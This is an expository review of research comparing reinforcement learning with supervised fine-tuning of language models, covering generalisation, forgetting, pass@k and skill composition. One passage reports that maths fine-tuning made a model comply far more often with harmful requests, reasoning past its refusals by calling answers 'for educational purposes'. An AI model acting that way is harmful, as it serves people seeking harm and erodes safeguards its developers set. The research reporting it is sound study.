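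Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 models, a smaller transformer and a non-transformer network called Mamba on 200,000 maps. The models learned the training examples perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, they found the right route about as often as random guessing would, which is around 20% of the time with five paths. When given a random first step, the models followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. This failure differs from compounding error because the model goes wrong at its first decision and makes no further mistakes.

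Two changes to the prediction task fixed the failure without any reward. The first had the model write the route backwards from the goal. Each place then has only one possible predecessor, and even models trained from scratch solved the task. The second hid the correct earlier steps during training, so the model had to predict the entire route from the map. This removes the shortcut, but it worked only on some of the easier maps. On most maps, the models couldn't learn even the training examples. Where it worked, GPT-2 learned the end of the route first, as one would expect if it was working backwards.

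Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't test RL, and it isn't obvious that RL would help if the model still had to write the route immediately. A model that follows paths correctly succeeds whenever its first step is right, so an outcome reward would provide information only about the correct first step, which the training data already contains. RL might help if the model could write some working before the route and sometimes traced the path backwards there, since the reward could then make backward tracing more common, as in the parity task.

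The experiment shows that a model can fit its training text perfectly without learning the planning behind it. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that something similar happens with stories, where an author may choose the backstory before writing the conflict, even though the conflict comes first on the page. The experiment doesn't show that reasoning models have the same weakness, because they write out working before they answer.

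### Planning on a map the model has to learn

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, also treat planning as finding a path, but their map is the same in every example and never appears in the prompt, so the model has to learn it from sample routes. In one of their maps, which represents a standard planning test called Blocksworld, each place is an arrangement of coloured blocks and each connection is a legal move.

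Their theory assumes that the model's choice of next place depends only on where it is and where it is going. Let $N(g,s,k)$ be the number of times a training route to goal $g$ went from place $s$ to place $k$. They prove that the best policy under the SFT loss copies these frequencies:

$$\pi(k \mid g, s) = \frac{N(g,s,k)}{\sum_{k'} N(g,s,k')}$$

The model should therefore never make a move from $s$ that does not appear in a training route to that goal, even if the move also leads to the goal. But if no training route to that goal passed through $s$, every move from $s$ fits the data equally well. Minimizing the loss does not require the model to combine a route from A to B with one from B to C.

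This describes what the loss requires, and a real network may behave differently. The theorem allows the model to treat every pair of place and goal separately, whereas real networks share parameters between pairs and may generalise correctly to ones they haven't seen. In the Blocksworld experiment, however, the SFT model learned some rare moves poorly even though every legal move appeared in its training data, and models trained with RL learned them better.

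Wang and colleagues also prove the equivalence described earlier between policy gradients and SFT on the model's own successful attempts. They attribute RL's advantage to exploration, which lets the model find valid routes missing from the original data. The reward also depends on an external check of whether a route is valid, so RL receives information about the map that SFT doesn't.

In a test of this idea, a one-layer transformer trained on routes between about 20% of the connected pairs of places on a random map of 100 places, and had to plan routes between the rest. Continuing SFT on the same routes steadily lowered its accuracy on the unseen pairs, while policy-gradient training raised it.

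Policy gradients also made the model's routes less varied. Wang and colleagues prove that once the model makes only valid moves, its choices on average drift further from an even split between them. Suppose X and Y are both valid and the model chooses each half the time. If it happens to choose X, the reward makes it more likely to choose X again, and choosing X again raises that probability further. Neither move is favoured over many training runs, but in any single run the model tends to settle on one. In the experiment, the model ended up with a single route for each pair, and its accuracy on unseen pairs fell as its routes became less varied.

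This proof relies on every success earning a reward of 1. With leave-one-out or GRPO, the model would stop changing once every attempt succeeded. Its outputs could still become less varied before that point. A later section discusses evidence of this from language models given many attempts at each problem.

A KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ preserves some variety. When training settles, every move the model still makes has a probability that satisfies

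$$\pi(k) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(k)\, e^{p(k)/\lambda}$$

where $p(k)$ is the chance that a route using move $k$ turns out to be valid. Suppose the base model gives 60% and 10% to two moves that always work and 30% to one that never does. With $\lambda = 0.5$, these become 81%, 13.5% and 5.5%. The second good move survives, but so does the bad one. The penalty therefore helps when the base model is already good and holds back learning when it is poor.

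Wang and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which trains the network to estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of each move instead of adjusting probabilities directly. They prove that a model that keeps trying every move can learn to rate all valid moves equally, which preserves its variety. But Q-learning worked only when the model received feedback on each step, with a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for each illegal move. Its accuracy fell almost to zero with an outcome reward alone. With feedback on each step, Q-learning did much better on unseen pairs than policy gradients, but the policy gradients received only outcome rewards, so the extra feedback may explain part of the difference.

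## Does reinforcement learning generalise better than supervised fine-tuning?

Training a model on one task can teach it a skill that carries over to other tasks, such as checking its work. It can also make the model lose an ability it already had, such as following unfamiliar instructions. A test on new cases measures the combined effect. In the best-known comparison of SFT and RL, "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes", lost abilities explain more of the result than the title suggests.

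### One rule in training, another in the test

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads both text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model must combine the values of four cards into an equation that equals 24, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand includes at least one of them. In a navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It uses compass commands such as "north" in training and relative commands such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always states the current rule.

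Chu and colleagues started with a model that had already been through some SFT. They gave one copy more SFT on expert answers and trained another with PPO, using roughly equal compute. During RL, the model saw a checker's message after each wrong answer and could try again, with up to five attempts in the card game and two in navigation. The table shows the results under the new rule, measured as the share of hands solved in the card game and the share of individual steps chosen correctly in navigation.

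| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

RL improved all four scores and SFT lowered all four. On text navigation, RL raised the score by 11.0 points and SFT lowered it by 79.5, leaving the two trained models 90.5 points apart. On the text card game, RL raised the score by 3.5 points and SFT lowered it by 8.1, leaving a gap of 11.6. Most of each gap therefore comes from SFT damaging an ability that the starting model had. The evidence that RL taught a transferable skill is weaker, especially in the card game, where the RL model still failed on 85% of hands.

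RL's gain in the card game also depended on retries. With one attempt per hand, RL improved the model's score under the new rule by 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points with ten attempts. In navigation, scoring single steps overstates the models' ability. When the input was images, models trained with either method completed at most 1% of whole routes under the new rule.

Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw while keeping the rules the same. After training on black cards, the model's success rate on red cards went from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL and to 13.7% with SFT. After training on routes in New York, its success rate on a test of 18 routes in nine cities went from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL and to 11.1% with SFT. RL's improvement, from 3 routes to 14, is large even for such a small test, but SFT's decline was only one route.

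RL made the model better at reading the cards in an image, and SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues suspect that SFT fitted the reasoning tokens at the expense of the tokens that name the cards, because reasoning tokens are more frequent. This resembles the argument that next-token prediction favours whatever fills most of the text. However, the RL reward included a penalty for misreading the cards, so RL trained this skill directly.

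Without any SFT, the model wrote long, rambling answers that the checker couldn't score, and every RL run failed. RL also failed when earlier SFT had overfitted the model so badly that it chose fewer than 1% of steps correctly under the new navigation rule. The title's claim about RL therefore applies to RL that follows a moderate amount of SFT.

### Varied instructions and worked reasoning

An SFT model that scores 1.3% under a new set of commands may have forgotten how to navigate, or it may still choose the right direction but name it with the old command. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found a way to distinguish these explanations, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". Both models scored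 zero when told to use numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols instead.

Lin and colleagues then built a fake version of the test, in which the prompt asked for numbers but the program accepted only the old words. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles and Llama 90%. The models could still solve Sokoban, but they ignored the part of the prompt that had never changed during training. Early in SFT they had followed new instructions fairly well, but they stopped as training continued.

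The obvious remedy is to vary the instructions. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues replaced the four commands with random words and explained those words in the prompt. In the card game, they trained on several values for the face cards. They also tried demonstrations that included the reasoning as well as the answer. The table gives success rates for Qwen. "Harder Sokoban" has a 10 × 10 grid and two boxes, while the training puzzles had a 6 × 6 grid and one box. The last column gives results under the same new rule that Chu and colleagues used.

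| Training | Sokoban, trained commands | Sokoban, arbitrary symbols | Harder Sokoban | Cards, trained rule | Cards, face cards 11 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 6% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 84% | 9% | 78% | 7% |
| SFT, reasoning | 100% | 22% | 28% | 95% | 86% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 100% | 40% | 96% | 89% |
| RL | 90% | 55% | 10% | 93% | 80% |

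Varied prompts solved the problem of new commands in Sokoban. In the card game, they raised Qwen's accuracy from about 24% to 70% when all the face cards counted as 5 or 7, but barely helped when the face cards counted as 11 to 13. So the model had learned to read the rule, but probably still had trouble calculating with numbers above 10, which did not appear in its training. Adding worked reasoning largely fixed that. With both varied prompts and worked reasoning, SFT did better than RL in every column.

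Chu and colleagues had also tried changing the data. They trained on attempts that contained errors and the checker's messages, saw the same decline, and concluded that SFT itself causes memorisation. But they still trained on only one rule, so the model could still ignore the rule.

Lin and colleagues' results don't show that SFT can do without RL, because the SFT models imitated worked reasoning from Qwen3-8B, which the team had already trained with RL on each task. The RL models also had a brief period of SFT on such reasoning before their own RL, but the description of the set-up doesn't make clear whether they trained on varied prompts. RL went badly for Llama on Sokoban, where the model solved only 43% of puzzles even with the commands used in training, so RL is a weak comparison for SFT there. RL kept one clear lead, in the card game with five cards instead of four, where Llama solved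 37% of hands after RL and 23% after the best SFT.

### Longer training, better solutions and stronger models

Mathematics is a more realistic test, because developers use it heavily in training and hope that the reasoning will carry over to other subjects. Maggie Huan and colleagues compared the two methods in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). Models trained on mathematics with RL also improved on other kinds of reasoning and on tasks that need little reasoning. Models trained with SFT often got worse at the tasks that need little reasoning.

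Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, first repeated this kind of short SFT by training Qwen3-14B-Base once through about 20,000 maths problems, with long worked solutions by Qwen3-32B that reached correct answers. Maths scores rose substantially but instruction-following scores fell, in line with the earlier finding. They then trained the model for eight passes through the same data. The table shows scores before training, after 20 of the 640 updates, when they were lowest, and at the end. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its answer.

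| Test | Before | Lowest | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8% | 68.2% | 95.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 14.8% | 55.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 41.8% | 28.3% | 63.3% |
| IFEval | 64.2% | 36.1% | 68.9% |

By the end of SFT on mathematics, the model had improved at both programming and instruction-following, though a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that the training damaged them. Performance reached its lowest point as the model's answers became much longer. On LiveCodeBench, they grew from about 800 tokens to 22,000 after 40 updates, often with repetitive, unproductive searches, and then shrank to about 12,500 as accuracy recovered.

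Repetition mattered as well as the number of updates. With the same batch size and number of updates, Ren and colleagues got a GPQA score of 59.9% from eight passes through 2,500 examples and 46.8% from one pass through 20,000. Too much training eventually reduced performance, most clearly when they doubled both the learning rate and the number of passes and never lowered the rate during training.

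The quality of the solutions also made a large difference. Ren and colleagues kept the same problems but replaced the long solutions with short human-written ones from the NuminaMath collection, some of which skipped steps. The model's score fell to 20.4% on LiveCodeBench, 52.8% on IFEval, and even on MATH-500 it fell to 74.8%.

A third dataset contained only Countdown, an arithmetic game much like the card game, with long solutions that included trying combinations, backtracking and checking the results. Training on it raised the MATH-500 score to 91.5% and the LiveCodeBench score to 43.8%, though the IFEval score fell slightly to 61.3%. Countdown teaches very little mathematics and no programming, so the gains are good evidence that SFT can teach a general way of working through problems.

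Smaller models gained less from the same data. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored lower after training than before on MATH-500, LiveCodeBench, GPQA and IFEval, although it improved from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It had learned to write as if it were checking its work without actually checking it. In one maths answer, it repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens.

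Chu and colleagues used neither long solutions nor a model known for strong reasoning, and Huan and colleagues trained only briefly. Ren and colleagues changed these conditions and found broad transfer from SFT. They did not repeat the card game or the navigation task, so their results don't show that longer training would have prevented the collapse on those tasks. Lin and colleagues found that further training on a fixed prompt made that collapse worse.

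### Why does RL forget less?

A fixed prompt explains how SFT could teach a model to ignore its instructions, but not why RL left the model able to follow them, since Chu and colleagues used a single rule in RL too. The navigation reward can't explain this either, because it marked each action as correct or incorrect and so gave RL no special information about long-term results.

*RL's Razor* (2025), by Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal, proposes an answer based on how far training moves the model. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, SFT causes more forgetting than RL, and the forgetting is associated with a larger shift in the model's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence. RL tends to stay closer to the starting model because it trains on the model's own attempts.

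A short calculation shows why training on the model's own successes is a small step. Suppose the starting model $\pi_0$ gives a correct answer with probability $J$, and let $\pi^*$ be the same model with all the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. For any policy $q$ that gives only correct answers,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi^*) + \log\frac{1}{J}$$

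The first term on the right is zero when $q = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. So of all the policies that always succeed, $\pi^*$ is the closest to the starting model, and it keeps that model's correct answers in their original proportions. Training the model to imitate only its own successful attempts leads to exactly this policy if there is enough data.

For example, suppose a model answers a question correctly in its own style 40% of the time, correctly in a teacher's style 2% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Removing the wrong answers gives a divergence of $\log(1/0.42)$, or 0.87. Training the model to always answer correctly in the teacher's style gives $\log(1/0.02)$, or 3.91. Both resulting models always answer correctly, but the second has changed much more and, if Shenfeld and colleagues are right, will probably have forgotten more.

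Policy-gradient RL isn't guaranteed to end at the successful policy closest to the starting model. In the planning experiments described earlier, it settled on one route when several were valid, which moved it further from the starting model than necessary. The argument also requires the starting model to succeed sometimes, because if its success rate $J$ is tiny, even the closest successful policy is far away.

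Huan and colleagues reported the same pattern in mathematics, with RL models staying closer to the starting model than SFT models did. This supports the explanation, but a correlation between distance and forgetting doesn't show that distance causes forgetting. Lin and colleagues tested the idea more directly by adding a penalty to SFT for moving away from the starting model. The penalty helped models trained with answer-only SFT follow new instructions, but less than varied prompts did, and it sometimes reduced performance on the original task and on harder puzzles. Staying close therefore helps, but a model can move some distance without losing an ability if its training data includes tasks that use that ability.

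The explanation depends on where the training text comes from, so it isn't specific to rewards. On-policy distillation also trains a model on its own text and might limit forgetting in the same way, as long as the teacher doesn't move the model far from its starting point. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), by Howard Chen and colleagues, also links RL's better retention to on-policy data.

A model can do well on reasoning tests and still have lost other behaviour. Ren and colleagues gave their models harmful requests before and after SFT on mathematics. Qwen3-14B-Base complied with 20.0% before training and 53.7% after training on long solutions. When they removed the exploratory reasoning from the same solutions, the rate rose only to 23.3%. After training on the full solutions, the model often reasoned its way to complying, for instance by deciding that an answer would be "for educational purposes".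 Ren and colleagues suggest that it had learned to persist through obstacles and treated its own reluctance as one. They report no such test for RL, so it isn't clear whether RL would have preserved the refusals.

### Looking for the difference inside the network

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the source of RL's advantage in the networks' internal activity. They trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B for one pass through the 47,000 maths problems used by Huan and colleagues. One copy of each model learned by SFT from correct solutions by Qwen3-32B, and the other by GRPO with a reward for the right final answer. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and SciQ tests scientific knowledge.

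| Model | Test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 26.0% | 68.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | CommonsenseQA | 20.1% | 19.6% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | SciQ | 78.5% | 51.8% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 40.0% | 69.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 30.1% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SciQ | 86.9% | 79.4% | 90.7% |

RL mostly kept or improved the models' performance on general questions, while SFT often lowered it. However, Qwen3-4B-Base started at 26.0% on MATH-500, while Ren and colleagues measured 70.8% for the same model, so the score depends heavily on the test set-up. Part of RL's apparent gain may come from learning to answer in a form that the test accepts.

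To compare the networks, Shi and colleagues used a sparse crosscoder. This is a separate network that describes the activity of two or more models with a shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It encodes the activity at a middle layer into feature strengths $f$ and then reconstructs each model's activity from them:

$$\hat a^{(i)} = W^{(i)} f + b^{(i)}$$

Here $i$ identifies the model. A column of $W^{(i)}$ gives the contribution of one feature to that model's activity. If $w_T$ and $w_O$ are the sizes of the feature's columns for the trained and original models, the ratio

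$$\frac{w_T}{w_O + w_T}$$

is 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally, close to 1 for one that only the trained model uses, and close to 0 for one that training removed.

Most features were near 0.5 after both kinds of training, but SFT produced many more near the extremes, which suggests that it added and discarded more features than RL did. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a single crosscoder on the original, SFT and RL models together, and in another experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This fits the finding that RL changes a model less, but it doesn't show that the difference affects performance.

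Shi and colleagues also tracked how the features changed during training. SFT's distinctive features seemed to stabilise early, while RL's kept changing until near the end. This result is harder to trust because they trained a separate crosscoder for each stage, and they point out elsewhere that separately trained crosscoders may learn entirely different features. They do not explain how they matched features between stages.

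Shi and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that a few features control generalisation. For each of five general tests, they took the questions that the original model got wrong and the RL model got right, and looked for features that were more active in the RL model. Fifty features met this criterion on all five tests for Qwen3-4B, and 16 did for Qwen2.5-7B. Switching these features off made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Forcing them to a high value in the original models made those models answer 12.5% to 56% of the questions correctly. The effects also appeared on two tests that the researchers had not used to choose the features.

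These numbers are hard to interpret because the RL model had answered all of the questions correctly and the original model had answered them all wrongly. Any disturbance could therefore only lower the RL model's score and raise the original model's. On a question with four options, a model that switches from a wrong answer to another at random will be right a third of the time. PIQA, one of the additional tests, has only two options, so any switch from a wrong answer gives the right one. Changing an equal number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone, but Shi and colleagues report no such control. They also did not intervene on the SFT models. The experiments therefore suggest that the features influence the RL models' answers, but don't establish that they are the reason RL generalises better than SFT.

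### What remains when the problems and starting model match?

Ren and colleagues made a similar comparison with a larger model and much longer SFT. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with SFT and with GRPO on the same maths problems, using the same batch size, maximum response length and number of updates.

| Test | Before | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8% | 95.1% | 86.6% |
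| AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 66.0% | 19.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 55.1% | 44.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 41.8% | 63.3% | 51.2% |
| IFEval | 64.2% | 68.9% | 65.9% |

Here SFT was ahead on every test in the table, including those outside mathematics. A second GRPO run, which rewarded the required format even when the answer was wrong, scored 69.7% on IFEval, slightly above SFT, but did worse than the first run on the reasoning tests. Ren and colleagues don't conclude that SFT is generally better, because GRPO is sensitive to reward design and they did not match the total compute.

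The two methods also used different information. SFT trained the model on complete solutions from a stronger model, while GRPO used only scores for the model's own attempts. The same was true in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, where RL did better. The rankings could differ because Shi and colleagues stopped SFT after one pass, or because of the larger model or the choice of tests. Neither result supports a general rule that one method teaches more transferable skills.

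RL's advantage in keeping old abilities is better supported. In both comparisons, RL improved scores outside mathematics or left them nearly unchanged. SFT raised some of these scores substantially but cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on CommonsenseQA by more than half. SFT can therefore match or beat RL, but it depends more on varied prompts, good solutions, enough training and a capable model. These comparisons use puzzles, mathematics and short questions, so results may differ on long tasks with tools.

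The good solutions often came from RL-trained models. Lin and colleagues used one to write theirs, and Ren and colleagues got similar results whether the teacher was Qwen3-32B or DeepSeek-R1. SFT can pass on reasoning that generalises, but these experiments don't show that people could have written equally useful demonstrations. The human-written solutions that Ren and colleagues tried were short and uneven, so they aren't a fair test of careful human work.

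Even when RL and SFT use the same problems and starting model, the answers they train on come from different sources. SFT on a model's own fresh successes amounts to the simplest policy-gradient method, so any advantage of RL over ordinary SFT must come from training on the model's own current attempts, from also using the failed attempts, or from the reward's choice of which attempts to reinforce. None of these four studies varied these three factors one at a time.

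## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

RL can raise a model's score by teaching it to solve new problems or by making it more consistent on problems it already solved some of the time. Researchers try to tell these two effects apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct.

### How pass@k separates the two

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

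$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first with probability 0.30 and the second with probability 0.02. After RL, the model solves the first with probability 0.90 and never solves the second. The table gives the average over both problems.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
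| 100 | 93% | 50% |

With one attempt, the RL-trained model does almost three times as well as the base model. The base model overtakes it at seven attempts, because a 2% chance of success on each attempt adds up over repeated attempts. In this example, RL made one ability more reliable and eliminated another. If RL had taught the model to solve new problems without losing the ability to solve old ones, the RL-trained model would have stayed ahead at large $k$.

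Researchers don't know $p$, so they sample $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ attempts contains at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 4 correct answers in 64 attempts, pass@8 comes to about 42%.

### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues found a similar crossover in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared RL-trained models with their base models on six maths tests, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models scored higher at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at $k=128$. The same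 pattern appeared on programming problems and on maths problems with pictures.

In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. The base model could also solve nearly all of the AIME 2024 problems that the RL-trained model solved.

Yue and colleagues also used perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) to measure how well the base model predicted the RL-trained model's solutions. These solutions were as predictable as the base model's own most typical ones, which suggests that RL had selected from what the base model already wrote. However, this check covered only two problems, and an average over a long solution can hide a few improbable tokens that determine whether the solution works.

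Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL methods stay within what the base model can do, whereas distillation from a stronger model such as DeepSeek-R1 can add new ways of reasoning.

Lost variety explains some of the decline. Raising the RL-trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but it remained lower than the base model's. A small KL penalty, which in theory preserves variety, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. For each of the six RL algorithms tested, pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so RL had made only part of the base model's ability reliable.

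### Similar gains without training

If RL mostly makes likely solutions more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model might have the same effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by drawing whole answers $x$ with probability proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p(x)$ is the base model's probability of $x$ and $\alpha > 1$.

Sharpening the distribution over full solutions is different from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose a model begins a solution with step A 40% of the time and always continues it the same way. It begins with step B 60% of the time and then chooses equally among three continuations, so each full solution through B has a probability of 20%. With $\alpha=2$, lowering the temperature at the first step raises B's share to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of the full solutions and renormalizing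 instead raises A's share to 57%, because A leads to the single most likely solution.

Nobody can calculate these shares for every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate them. The model writes part of an answer, goes back to a random point, and rewrites everything after it. The program then picks the old or new version at random, favouring the one to which the base model assigns a higher probability. It repeats this many times as the answer grows, without checking whether anything is correct.

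Karan and Du report that single answers produced this way were nearly as accurate as those of GRPO-trained models on MATH-500, and more accurate on some tasks outside mathematics, including the programming test HumanEval. The answers also stayed varied, so pass@k was much higher than after RL. The method needs extra compute for every answer, whereas RL uses most of its extra compute during training. The results show that a base model's probabilities can be used to find good solutions on these tests, so a large rise in pass@1 isn't evidence of a new ability. RL may still work differently, since two methods can reach similar scores by solving different problems.

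### Can RL combine known skills into new ones?

Web text contains so much mathematics that it is hard to say what a base model has never learned. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing 25 functions that change a string of letters. One removes repeated letters and another puts brackets around each letter, but they have uninformative names such as "func_16". The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the individual functions by SFT. They then trained it with GRPO on problems that applied two functions in a row, rewarding correct final strings and providing no worked examples.

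The test used functions that had not appeared in the RL problems. Accuracy on chains of three functions rose from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%. Models trained with RL on single functions, or fine-tuned on correct solutions to the two-function problems, solved almost none of these longer chains. RL also raised pass@k substantially on hard problems where the base model's pass@k was near zero, as one would expect if RL had added a new ability.

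The skill carried over to Countdown, an arithmetic game. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills but had practised combining only string functions solved 35% of three-step Countdown problems.

Other experiments suggest that models learn to combine skills only when the training problems require it. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on two mathematical skills separately often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but the models almost always failed on problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems into two-part prompts for training. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way scored 69.4% on three-part prompts, compared with 40.3% after RL on the original problems. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. These are average accuracies, so the gains could reflect greater reliability as well as new skill.

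In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) looked at the structure of Countdown solutions. After RL, models could handle more numbers than they had seen in training and use unfamiliar arrangements of operations. They learned balanced expressions such as $(a+b)\times(c-d)$ before deeply nested ones, and still struggled with forms like $a-(b\times(c+d))$.

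Models may still need to see some examples of combined skills before RL can help them combine more. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models practised chains of three to five algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. RL helped a great deal if earlier SFT had included two-part chains, but not at all if it had covered only the separate skills. This conflicts with the findings of Yuan and colleagues, whose model had seen no combinations before RL. The difficulty of the first RL problems may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues began with chains of two, which a model that knows the separate functions can sometimes solve by chance. A model that starts with chains of three to five may never produce a correct answer for RL to reinforce.

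It is also unclear why fine-tuning on correct solutions worked so much worse than RL. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* attributes a similar gap to RL-trained models being more selective. Fine-tuned models tried many shortcuts, a lot of them invalid, while RL-trained models concentrated on valid combinations they could reuse.

### Reaching problems the base model never solved

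In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to give RL a starting point on problems where every attempt fails. They let the model attempt each training problem up to 256 times. A teacher model then wrote solutions to a few problems that the model had solved rarely or never, and the model trained on these solutions with SFT. They then ran GRPO on problems hard enough to be useful but not so hard that all attempts failed. They repeated this process for three rounds on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using only 20 to 43 teacher solutions per round.

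Curriculum training raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the base versions left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. The curriculum-trained versions solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base versions had solved.

The result can't be credited to RL alone, because the teacher's solutions may have supplied the new methods, and Cai and colleagues report no version trained on those solutions without RL. The test set-up may also have cut off or rejected good answers. One starting model, an 8-billion-parameter network that DeepSeek had distilled from a later version of R1, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt, although DeepSeek had reported 55.5% for an older and smaller distilled model. Some of the "new" problems may therefore be ones the model could already solve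 but had to learn to answer in an acceptable form.

Ordinary RL did not always narrow the range of solved problems either. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on all three tests, including from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025, a slightly larger increase than with the curriculum. Cai and colleagues also cite *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, for the finding that longer, carefully controlled RL can expand what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall as training went on, so longer training probably isn't enough without careful control.

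### Giving rare successes more weight

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the narrowing to the objective itself. Their method, MaxRL, maximises the logarithm of the probability $p$ of a correct answer, whereas ordinary RL with a right-or-wrong reward maximises $p$. The likelihood here is that of being correct, in whatever words, and not that of a recorded text as in imitation. The gradient of the logarithm is a sum over every number of attempts:

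$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

Ordinary RL keeps only the first term, pass@1. The full sum equals $\nabla p / p$, so it gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves. In the two-problem example, the full sum weights the base model's gradient by 3.3 on the first problem and 50 on the second, whereas ordinary RL weights both by 1.

In practice, MaxRL subtracts the average score of a group of attempts from each attempt's score, then divides the difference by that average. The table compares the resulting advantage of each successful attempt in a group of 16 with the advantages under the two methods described earlier.

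| Successes in 16 attempts | Leave-one-out | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.9 | 15 |

If all 16 attempts fail, MaxRL makes no update either, so it protects rare abilities but can't produce a first success. With a group of 16, the objective includes only the first 16 terms of the sum, and larger groups bring it closer to the full logarithm.

Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems and tested each on four sets of problems. MaxRL had higher pass@k than both the base model and GRPO in seven of the eight cases, with pass@1 similar to or higher than GRPO's. GRPO again did comparatively worse at large $k$. With a perfect checker, the MaxRL models needed 2 to 19 times fewer samples than the GRPO models to do equally well.

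Their smaller experiments suggest that limited data contribute to the problem. When they trained a small language model for up to 50 passes over the same school maths problems, GRPO and leave-one-out greatly reduced pass@k. When they trained on a million different mazes, both methods improved on the base model even at $k=2{,}048$, though MaxRL improved more.

### When pass@k misleads

A model can reach a correct answer by luck if it has enough attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would solve 23% of problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. On four-option questions, it would solve 99% within 16 attempts.

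Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. On the school maths set GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems that the researchers could judge clearly. The samples are small, but the programming results also suggest that the base model's correct answers are not just lucky guesses, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

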